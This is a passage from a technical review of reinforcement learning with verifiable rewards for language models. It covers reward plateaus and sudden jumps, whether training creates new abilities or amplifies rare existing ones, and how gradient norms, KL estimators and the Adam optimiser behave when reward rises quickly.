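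With a pass/fail reward from the start, all attempts within each group received the same reward, and training made no progress. Partial credit, the share of test cases a program passes, worked better at first. The reward rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, but still fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. This may be because partial credit also rewards bad programs. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

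Only the combination of the two succeeded, and the plateau and the jump both came after the switch to pass/fail. A run of 1,000 updates took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so the plateau lasted more than a day. The final policy solved nearly all of the test puzzles, which it had not trained on, and this is good evidence that the jump was real and that the policy had learned the intended task.

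However, the run provides no evidence about spikes. Sun and colleagues set the KL penalty weight to zero and published no curves of the gradient norm or any KL divergence.

### Other runs on the same benchmark

A second jump occurred in training on bouncing-ball problems, where the policy has to write a Python function that predicts a ball's position at a given time as it bounces inside a polygon. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so the researchers skipped the warm-up and trained on pass/fail alone. They used 6,000 problems from six families, including some with a rotating or moving container and others with gravity or several balls. The success rate stayed near zero until about update 200 and then rose to about 70%.

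They then tested how well the new skill carried over to new problems. The policy solved 70–85% of new problems of the basic kind, and 50–75%, 15–50% and less than 10% at the next three difficulty levels. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had only seen separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves. Before training it had solved almost none of these. Sun and colleagues think that combining skills is easier in code than in mathematics because a program can merge two pieces of simulation without a new reasoning step. The policy still solved almost no scenes whose starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path forever.

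The pattern also appeared with a larger model from another family, Nemotron-14B, on the HAS puzzles, and with Qwen3-4B on REGEX, a family of puzzles about repeating colour patterns. The REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the policy had mastered the task. In a separate comparison on REGEX, a policy trained from scratch on pass/fail rewards improved slowly, with occasional setbacks, while one with 100 warm-up updates improved faster and more steadily. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the task.

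Warm-up did not always help. The PREPEND puzzles ask for a factory that puts given colours at the front of the tape, which is awkward because the machines can add colours only at the back. Partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the policy never produced a complete solution.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they resembled the target. In one experiment the policy trained first on basic puzzles, then on one of two about equally hard intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. The policy mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR, in which the colours stand for binary digits and the factory has to compare numbers. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns on a tape, so a policy that has learned one has some of what it needs for the other.

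### Ladders and gaps in difficulty

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, presents a theory of how easy problems prepare a policy for harder ones. Each problem in the analysis gives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. It is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. Training only has to teach its attention layer, which selects what to read from the prompt, to find the right operation at each step.

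Let $\Delta$ be roughly the probability of getting one step right. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on problems of length $L$ and the push that they exert on the attention weights are then

$$J_L\approx\Delta^L,\qquad \text{push}\propto\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

A policy that gets 80% of steps right solves 33% of five-step problems, 3.5% of fifteen-step problems and 0.04% of thirty-five-step problems. Long problems therefore contribute almost nothing until single steps are very reliable. With the same weights, the policy is also less reliable at each step of a longer problem, because attention has to pick one operation from a longer list.

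The factor $1-\Delta$ weakens the push from problems that the policy has nearly mastered. For five-step problems, the push peaks when the policy gets about 83% of the steps right, and at 99.9% it is about one sixty-seventh as strong. If the next level of difficulty starts to respond before then, its own push takes over and learning continues. If the next level is too far away, the weights still have a long way to improve, with only the fading push from the mastered problems to move them. Meanwhile, reward barely changes on either level, even though attention is still becoming more accurate.

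The main theorems make this precise for a mixture of lengths in which each is $R$ times the one before. Huang and colleagues count a level as visible when its success rate reaches 1% and as mastered at 99%. If $R$ is large, meaning that it grows with the size of the problem, the wait between mastering one level and seeing progress on the next is about

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C_B-1}$$

updates, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $L_{\max}$ is the greatest length, $\eta$ the learning rate, $d$ the number of possible states and $C_B$ a constant that reflects how firmly the network learned single operations. The rise from 1% to 99% then takes at most about $L_{\max}L/\eta$ updates for a level of length $L$, which is far less when $d$ is large. If $R$ is a fixed number such as 2 or 3, the wait shrinks by a factor of at least about $d^{\,C_B^2/(C_B+R)}$.

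The bound on the rise is the same whether difficulty increases gradually or with wide gaps between levels. When it increases gradually, performance on each level can still rise quickly, but the rises follow closely on one another, so the average over all levels improves steadily. When the gaps are wide, the same quick rises are far apart and look like jumps.

The experiments support the claim about plateaus better than the claim about jumps. In a small synthetic experiment, training on problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45 together produced steady progress from one length to the next. When the lengths were 5 and 35, scores on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout training.

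Huang and colleagues also trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, using GRPO for 1,000 updates. When trained on one length at a time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy on three-digit and four-digit numbers within 100 updates but never solved a five-digit problem. When trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, the same model improved in steps, and accuracy on each length began to rise quickly soon after accuracy on the length below it. When the mixture contained only three, six and nine digits, six-digit accuracy had a long plateau and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero.

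The ladder and the gapped mixture both went up to nine digits, so comparing them is a fair test of the gaps. The matching comparison for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is less fair because the mixture with wider gaps (4, 10 and 18 digits) also contained much harder problems than the other mixture (4, 6 and 10 digits). In every experiment with wide gaps, performance on the hardest level stayed flat for the whole run, which is equally consistent with a very long plateau and with a policy that would never have learned that level.

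The theory also varies only problem length. This limitation matters because, in DELTA, two families of similar difficulty, REGEX and COMPR, prepared the policy very differently for HAS.

### Runs with a short plateau, or none

Many reward curves look much less dramatic. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Reward rose slowly over the first 10% of training, quickly over the next 10% and very little after that. In DELTA, by contrast, the plateau was many times longer than the rise.

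Even that slow start may be slight. Ghosh and colleagues summarise their curves with the formula

$$R(t,M)=R_{\text{steady}}\left(1-e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right)$$

where $t$ is training time and $M$ is model size. This curve is steepest at the very beginning, so it has no slow phase at all. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits a three-phase law to reward curves from three models and explains at least 91% of the variation in each. A fit that good shows that the curves were regular, but a smooth rise of almost any shape would be easy to fit to that standard.

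A model that starts out competent may skip the slow phase. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes a GRPO run with Qwen3-8B in which mean reward rose from 0.61 to 0.81 over 190 updates. It rose fastest in the first 40 updates. The growth equations in the previous section predict the same shape for a policy that starts above 50%.

Verma's "breakout" run, described in two chapters of the book, may have had no plateau. It trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and accuracy rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 updates. Verma writes that the run looked dead for nineteen updates, but accuracy had already risen by update 10.

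The training reward also rose early, from −0.96 to about −0.5 by update 10, and ended at −0.25. The validation figures fit a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On that scale, the policy's success rate on training problems rose from about 2% to 25% and then to 38%, a fast climb with hardly any plateau. The case for hidden reorganisation depends on entropy, but the table in the book lists entropy as "dipping" and "recovered" instead of giving values. The two chapters also give different figures for accuracy at update 10, about four times its starting level in one and about six times in the other's table.

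| Run | Success rate at the start | Flat stretch | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAS puzzles, Qwen3-4B (Sun and colleagues) | None seen; rare successes after warm-up | About 450 updates | Rise to nearly 100% |
| Bouncing balls, Qwen3-4B (Sun and colleagues) | Near zero | About 200 updates | Rise to about 70% |
| PREPEND puzzles, Qwen3-4B (Sun and colleagues) | None seen | Whole run | No rise |
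| Nine-digit multiplication with wide gaps, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Huang and colleagues) | Zero | 1,000 updates | No rise |
| Mathematics, 30-billion-parameter Qwen (Verma) | 1.2% | Fewer than 10 updates, if any | 29.7% by update 20 |
| Mathematics, four models (Ghosh and colleagues) | Varied by model | First 10% of training, not fully flat | Most of the gain in the next 10% |
| Code-based reasoning, Qwen3-8B (*The Imitation Game*) | Mean reward of 0.61 | None | Mean reward of 0.81 |

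Long plateaus thus appear when the problems resemble one another and the policy can solve almost none of them at first. Mixed sets that include some problems the policy can already solve tend to produce ordinary reward curves. Sun and colleagues warn that averages over such sets can hide jumps on the hardest problems, and they recommend tracking those problems separately.

### Did the policy discover the solution at the jump?

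Sun and colleagues describe the jump on HAS as the moment the policy discovers the key strategy. Their results do not rule out a simpler explanation, that the policy already produced occasional correct programs and training made them steadily more common.

The pass/fail stage began after the warm-up had raised the policy's success rate above zero. At 48 groups per update, the 450-update plateau contained 21,600 groups and 345,600 attempts. Even a success rate of 0.01%, the paper's upper limit for training on partial credit alone, would have produced about 35 correct programs in that time. A rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350, and the curve would still have looked flat. If any single stage took the policy from no solutions to some, it was the warm-up, which came hundreds of updates before the jump.

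An attempt to shorten the plateau supports the same conclusion. The researchers saved correct programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle reappeared, which made the jump happen earlier. They could replay only successes that the policy had already produced, so some successes must have come before the jump, and their scarcity was at least partly responsible for the delay.

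The strongest test of this explanation uses a much simpler setting. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, which gave them exact control over what each model knew before reinforcement learning. In a typical game, a key opens a chest, but it can fail by chance or because the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures, switching to the hammer is the better choice, and the researchers could set how rarely the training games included this switch.

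When switching was rare, most runs learned to switch for either all nine of the rules tested or none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for only some. The outcome depended largely on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number from the model before training and compared it with the results of 400 runs. The chance of learning to switch was 10% when about 10 such groups were expected, 50% at 35, and 90% at 80.

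This count explained several results that looked like failures of discovery. None of 90 runs learned to switch when switching appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the training budget, close to the predicted 15.1. With the same 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, 1 run in 10 took off, compared with 9 in 10 for groups of 4 or 16, because larger groups mean fewer groups.

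The number 35 also appears in the estimate for HAS, by coincidence. The threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, and the game models had at most 85 million parameters. The lesson for HAS is that a success rate too low to see on a chart can be enough to start a jump.

Amplification in these games also carried over between rules. In one run the policy never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other rules had strengthened a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. The HAS puzzles likewise share one method, so success on a few colour patterns could have spread to the rest, which would help explain why the average rose so steeply.

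An even faster jump occurred on a task where the source of the ability is known. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) reports training small transformers to work out whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of a certain symbol. A quarter of the training examples showed every intermediate step, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the model's most likely response was a short guess, which was right half the time. About a quarter of randomly sampled responses were long, and those were almost always right.

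Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 50% to 100% within a few updates, while the usual response grew from one step to 50. The model had already learned the procedure in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it the default. Someone who looked only at the most likely response would have thought the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

This doesn't prove that HAS worked the same way. The policy might have repeated a few lucky programs during the plateau and found the general method late. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help distinguish late discovery from amplification. The rate should rise through much of the plateau under amplification, for example from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, but stay level until shortly before the jump if the policy discovered the method late.

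### New abilities, or old ones made likelier?

The question about HAS is part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the dispute, according to Yao and colleagues, goes back to a 2025 result by Yue and colleagues. Models trained with RLVR did better than the base models they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models matched or beat them when each had many attempts. This suggested that the base models could already produce the solutions.

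Later work has strengthened parts of that case. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves, where training can make the policy favour a common wrong approach and lose a rare correct one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let a base model write its own answers but replaced a small number of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This combination had a higher pass@256 than the trained model. The base model must therefore already have had most of the ability to finish a solution. But favouring the base model's likelier answers did not consistently reproduce the gain on competition mathematics, so the replaced tokens also contributed.

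*Probe with Participation Trophies* applied 500 reinforcement-learning updates to each of several copies of the model OLMo-2, taken from successive points in its pretraining. Early copies gained little on school mathematics problems even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and some still later copies also improved greatly with random rewards. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so those gains must have drawn on something the model could already do. The results show the best accuracy any run reached at each point, so they may overstate a typical run's gain.

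*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internals and concludes that training changes the final choice of output but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that training built new reasoning behaviour, and takes as proof 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end. But a feature tied to some kind of reasoning could have been inactive early on because the policy rarely wrote that kind of reasoning, so this evidence does not rule out that training amplified reasoning behaviour the model already had.

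The best controlled evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which rules expand a letter into a string, such as b into dff. The model had to reduce a long string to the letter it came from, writing out all the steps within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that apply several rules at once, but its pretraining data contained only single rules.

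On the two hardest of five levels, the model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each before reinforcement learning. After it, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on problems from the three easier levels. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check every step the model wrote. At first, most steps applied a single rule. Valid steps that combined rules began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps from around iteration 12,500. By the end, most of these combined steps repeated shortcuts from earlier checkpoints.

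A comparison method that only imitated successful attempts improved faster at first, then levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that GRPO did better because it compares successes with failures on the same prompt. A bad step that sometimes appears in a successful attempt becomes less likely if it appears more often in failed ones. Their test on a full-sized model, Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result for simplifying logic circuits. Some of the shortcuts carried over to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

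New strategies also emerged in this case without a visible jump. Success within 16 attempts rose gradually as the shortcuts spread, although the published curves average three runs and could hide a sudden rise in any one of them. The policy still had to write each shortcut by chance before training could reinforce it. By repeatedly reinforcing parts, training built something that the starting model did not produce as a whole.

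*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning combined skills into new chains of reasoning when earlier training had taught the model the separate skills. Otherwise, it mostly amplified abilities the model already had. This fits the DELTA results, in which practice on REGEX, but not on COMPR, prepared the policy for HAS.

Evidence from ordinary mathematics problems is harder to interpret. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that the policy came to solve some of them during training. Part of this could be luck in the selection, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and the unchanged base model would have a 63% chance of solving it in the next 256. A second experiment is less open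 to that objection. When training used only problems that the base model had failed in all of eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. A fall in overall pass@256, which is the sceptics' main evidence, can therefore hide real gains on hard problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as expanding a policy's abilities. Yao and colleagues use pass@k, which counts an ability as new once the probability of a correct answer rises above about one in $k$. By that standard, the HAS run clearly expanded the policy's abilities, since it went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving almost every puzzle. But the run could still have only amplified correct programs that the policy already wrote rarely, say once in ten thousand attempts.

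## What gradient norm and KL do when reward rises quickly

Without gradient-norm and KL curves from the HAS run, we can still make a prediction using the one-number policy behind the growth equations. This policy has one working answer, which training makes more common, and no internal structure to reorganise, so any spikes in its gradient norm or KL must come from how fast the reward rises.

### Gradient norm

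When a policy has a single weight $\theta$, the gradient norm is the absolute value of the derivative with respect to $\theta$. Under the plain policy gradient, this is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. As the success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in two, the norm grows about 250-fold, from 0.001 to 0.25. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its norm is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows only about 16-fold over the same range, from 0.03 to 0.5.

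The 16-fold figure assumes very large groups. In groups of 16, the average push grows from about 0.004 to 0.48, or roughly 125-fold, because small groups limit the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. In all three cases the norm peaks and then falls as $p$ approaches 100%.

The connection between speed and gradient norm does not depend on having only one weight. A small step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ raises the expected reward by about

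$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2$$

Under plain gradient ascent, if reward rises 100 times faster at the jump than on the plateau, the norm of the exact gradient must be ten times larger at the jump, whatever behaviour the policy is learning. Under other optimisers, the gain in reward from a step is, to first order, at most the gradient norm times the distance the weights move, so a fast rise needs a large gradient, a large step or both.

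In this model the gradient norm peaks at a 50% success rate, which is also when reward rises fastest, so the spike coincides with the jump. The spike can still appear to come first on a chart. Under GRPO with large groups, the norm reaches half its peak at a success rate of only 7%, which still looks like the end of the plateau on a reward axis from 0 to 100%.

### Per-update KL

When $\theta$ changes by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about half of $(\Delta\theta)^2$ times the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to $\theta$. For this policy the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. Inserting the step that each method takes gives

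$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}})\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta\theta)^2=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\eta^2[p(1-p)]^3 & \text{plain gradient}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\eta^2[p(1-p)]^2 & \text{GRPO, large groups}\end{cases}$$

Per-update KL also peaks at a success rate of 50%, and its peak is much sharper than the gradient norm's. As the success rate rises from 0.1% to 50%, KL grows about 63,000-fold under GRPO and nearly 16 million-fold under the plain gradient. Under GRPO, KL exceeds half its maximum only while the success rate is between 23% and 77%.

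A weaker result holds for any policy and any optimiser. By Pinsker's inequality, an update that raises the average success rate by $\delta$ has a KL of at least $2\delta^2$ nats, measured over whole responses and averaged over prompts. A gain of ten percentage points in one update therefore requires at least 0.02 nats. A rise from near zero to 100% spread evenly over 50 updates would look like a jump after a plateau of 450 updates, but the minimum it requires is only 0.0008 nats per update.

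Trainers do not always record this quantity when it would be informative. If a trainer takes one gradient step per batch and compares the two policies before that step, the weights have not changed yet, so the logged value is zero apart from any numerical mismatch between trainer and sampler.

### KL to the reference

KL to the reference stays up after a lasting gain, so its curve shows a step instead of a spike. If the reference succeeds with probability $p_0$ and the current policy with probability $p$, then

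$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \ge\ p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

The right-hand side is the KL after sorting all responses into successes and failures. Sorting discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. The two sides are equal when training changes how often the policy succeeds but not the mix of responses within each class.

Raising the success rate from the reference policy's 0.1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats from the reference. If the reference had succeeded once in a million attempts, the minimum would be 12.1 nats, so making the solution a thousand times rarer only about doubles the minimum.

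The table gives the values for a reference that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, with a learning rate of 1 and large groups. KL is in nats.

| Success rate | Gradient norm, plain | Gradient norm, GRPO | Per-update KL, GRPO | KL to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0000005 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 2.8 |
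| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 5.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 6.8 |

The step in KL is much harder to see when the trainer logs an average per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, 5.9 nats is about 0.006 nats per token. Training also changes wording, layout and length, and if those changes added 0.01 nats per token, they would outweigh the whole step. A real jump in reward may therefore not be visible on the KL curve, and a large step in KL probably means that more than the policy's success rate changed.

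### What real batches add to the gradient norm

The formulas describe the exact gradient, but trainers log the norm of an estimate from a finite batch. If the batch contains $N$ independent rollouts, the squared norm of the estimate is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2=\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single rollout, and its trace adds up the noise over all the weights. With billions of weights, noise can account for most of the norm. (GRPO rollouts in the same group share a baseline, so they are not quite independent, but the noise term behaves in much the same way.)

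Noise can also produce a spike in gradient norm. In GRPO, the squared advantages sum to the group size in a mixed group, which has both successes and failures, and to zero in a group with all successes or all failures. If the rollouts' gradients have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the norm is proportional to the square root of the share of mixed groups. For groups of 16, that share is 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1% and almost 100% at a success rate of 50%, so the norm rises about eightfold even if the average gradient contains no useful direction.

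By the same arithmetic, the gradient norm should fluctuate from batch to batch on the plateau, where many batches contain no success. With Sun and colleagues' 48 groups per update, a batch with a single mixed group already has about 14% of the norm expected when every group is mixed.

This kind of variation is common. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) sampled four attempts at each of 1,376 terminal tasks, in which a model works by typing commands. For 61% of the tasks, all four attempts received the same reward. In *GHPO*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) note that the number of prompts with a usable signal can change a great deal from one update to the next, which makes the gradient noisier.

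The content of the first successes matters as well. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the gradient from one token, measured at any layer's activations, lies between two bounds that are both proportional to

$$|w|\,(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the token's probability and $w$ is approximately its advantage. A token with a probability of 5% therefore tends to push about 95 times as hard as one with a probability of 99%. A response that succeeds where nearly all others fail is likely to contain some unlikely tokens, and in a group of 16 it also receives an advantage of 3.9. A few early successes can raise the norm out of proportion to their number.

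Partial credit can keep the gradient norm high while reward is flat. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One of their three reward schemes gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format. Suppose one response in a group of five earns this 0.1 and the others earn nothing. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantage is 2 and theirs are −0.5, the same as if it had earned 1 for a correct answer. The policy is therefore pushed toward the right format as strongly as it would be toward a correct answer.

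Uniform groups can also contribute a gradient if the trainer uses a KL penalty and takes several steps on each batch. Once the mixed groups have moved the policy, the penalty on the uniform groups pulls it back towards where it was. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) removed this pull by having GRPO ignore uniform groups, and GRPO's final error on a small sequence task rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

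Clipping changes how gradient norm relates to KL. When gradient clipping shrinks a plain gradient step to a quarter of its length, the per-update KL falls to about a sixteenth, but the norm logged before clipping still shows the full spike. Ratio clipping can instead lower the norm while the policy is changing quickly, because it removes tokens from the gradient in later steps on the same batch.

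### Three ways to estimate a KL

An exact KL requires a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the tokens they sampled. The three usual estimators have the names k1, k2 and k3, which come from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. For KL to the reference, let $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a sampled token $y$. Then

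$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r$$

Averaged over many samples from the current policy, k1 and k3 give the true KL divergence. The average of k2 is slightly wrong when the policies are close and badly wrong when they are far apart. k1 can be negative for individual tokens, but k2 and k3 are never negative. *EP-GRPO* and Jayadas and colleagues both use k3.

k3 has a drawback when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one option and the reference does not, as may happen after a jump. If the reference gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the trained policy gives them 99.99% and 0.01%, the true KL at this position is 0.692 nats.

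| Estimator | Value for the common token | Value for the rare token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −8.5 | 0.692 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 36 | 0.244 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 4,990 | 0.692 |

k3 is far too low in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and enormous in the remaining one, so its distribution is heavy-tailed. In a batch of 768 responses with 1,000 tokens each, one occurrence of the rare token adds 0.0065 to the average k3 per token, slightly more than the minimum step from a jump in success from 0.1% to 90%. A KL spike that lasts for a single update can therefore come from a single token.

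Sampling settings can hide the problem and introduce another. *EP-GRPO* samples with a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. In the example, the rare token would never appear, so k3 would always be 0.193, less than a third of the true KL.

For per-update KL, the ratio is usually close to 1, so k2 and k3 nearly agree. If a token's probability changes by 5%, both are about 0.0012, while k1 is about 0.05 or -0.05, depending on the direction of the change. A k1 curve can therefore fall below zero and rise again while the policy changes steadily.

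### Adam after a quiet plateau

Adam, the usual optimiser, can make the policy move further at the start of a jump than later, even if the gradient stays the same size. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and its step is approximately

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v},\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2$$

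With the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $m$ reacts within about ten steps, but $v$ takes about a thousand. Suppose a large gradient $g$ arrives after several thousand steps in which the gradient was practically zero. The new averages are $m=0.1g$ and $v=0.001g^2$, so the weight moves by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx3.2$ times the learning rate. If the gradient stays at $g$, the step grows to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps, then shrinks over the next few hundred steps as $v$ catches up.

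Under the same conditions, one odd batch keeps moving the weights even if every later gradient is zero. The total movement is about 32 times the learning rate, most of it within 20 steps.

A real plateau weakens the effect, because its gradients are noisy and keep $v$ above zero. If the new gradient is 16 times the typical size on the plateau, the first step is about 1.4 times the learning rate. A first step of 3 times the learning rate takes a gradient roughly 100 times the typical size. Adam also corrects $v$ for having started at zero, and if the plateau ends only 450 steps into training, this correction lowers the first step from 3.2 to 1.9 times the learning rate. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $v$ reacts quickly enough that the first step is less than half the learning rate.

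Whatever the policy is learning, Adam can therefore make a reward jump steeper by briefly taking larger steps. The size of those steps depends on how long the plateau lasted and how small the gradients were during it. Per-update KL grows with the square of the step size, so a step three times larger raises it about ninefold.

### Comparing the model with measurements

Kaddour measured gradient norms in a setting close to the model's. A small transformer had to output a string of eight binary symbols in reverse and was rewarded only if the whole string was correct. Random guessing succeeds once in 256 attempts, and at the start of training about 90% of groups of 32 attempts contained no success. Kaddour trained the network with GRPO and with Target Policy Optimization (TPO), which first sets a target probability for each sampled response and then fits the policy to those targets.

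Under TPO, the gradient norm spiked while the network was learning, as the one-number policy predicts, and fell almost to zero by about episode 300, once the network had learned the task. With one gradient step per batch instead of four, the network learned more slowly, and the spike came later and faded more slowly. Both versions ended with an error below 0.1%.

GRPO's gradient norm stayed high after the error had levelled off at 12.7%, which Kaddour takes as a sign that the policy keeps moving instead of reaching a fixed point. The reason may be that many prompts remain partly solved, since the norm ordinarily stays high in that case under the model. If the policy solved every prompt 87.3% of the time, the norm would still be two thirds of its peak. If it always solved 87.3% of the prompts and never solved the rest, every answer in a group would get the same reward and the reward gradient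 would vanish.

The height and position of the spike depend on the algorithm as well. For a policy that chooses among ten actions, Kaddour derives the weight that each method gives to a prompt with success rate $p$. Multiplying by $1-p$ gives the push on the correct action:

$$\text{GRPO: }\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad \text{TPO: }\frac{27\,p(1-p)}{1+27p},\qquad \text{DG: }\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}$$

A third method, DG, scales each policy-gradient term by a smooth gate. The push peaks at 0.50 under GRPO, when the success rate is 50%; at 0.68 under TPO, when it is 16%; and at 0.17 under DG, when it is 41%. The timing and height of a spike can therefore differ between methods even when the policy learns the same answer.

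Under DG, the gradient norm stayed low throughout the string task, although the error fell to about 14%. In the successful run in *Closing the Loop*, the gradient norm was steady. So a missing spike does not show that the policy failed to learn.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) reports gradient growth at intermediate probabilities, but for single tokens. It studies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes ratio clipping. While PPO reuses a batch, the size of the gradient on a sampled token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, is

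$$|A|\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\pi$ the token's current probability and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ its probability when sampled. Suppose a token with a probability of 90% appears in a bad response. The first push against it is $0.10\,|A|$. As its probability falls, the push grows, reaching $0.22\,|A|$ at 72%, where the usual clipping stops it. Without clipping it would peak at 50% and then shrink.

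The paper reports the same pattern in training, where spikes typically occur on tokens with a probability near 50%, and mostly on those with a negative advantage. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ also appears in the one-number policy, but here it describes how training suppresses a token over several steps on one batch. These spikes can occur without a change in the success rate, so they do not confirm the model's explanation of a jump.

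### How papers interpret spikes

*EP-GRPO* gives the most favourable interpretation of gradient spikes. Its algorithm adds a signal based on how the policy's token probabilities differ from the reference, and this signal stays active in uniform groups. The paper attributes its occasional gradient spikes to the signal adding up over consecutive uniform steps. But trainers normally clear the gradient after each update, so the signal can add up only within one update. The algorithm also rescales the signal to a standard size in every group, which explains a higher norm throughout training better than it explains isolated spikes.

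The same paper links its KL spikes to unusual or difficult reasoning, but it tests neither explanation. Its ablations compare the accuracy and format of versions with and without the extra signal, but not their gradient norms or KL. All its runs used one random seed. The higher accuracy is evidence for the algorithm as a whole but does little to explain the spikes.

*Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* describes a run in which a model had to match a street-level panorama to one of five satellite images, with a reward that combined accuracy, format, length and repetition. The paper links gradient spikes early in the run to shifts among these rewards. This is plausible because its formula for the advantage subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a wider spread of rewards directly enlarges the gradient. The spread was widest early in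 training.

KL to the reference fluctuated at a different point, after responses had begun to hit the 2,048-token limit. Reward collapsed at that limit before recovering, so the KL fluctuations accompanied a failure, and KL was stable when reward later rose. These are observations from training curves, and the paper did not vary the reward components to test which one caused the spikes.

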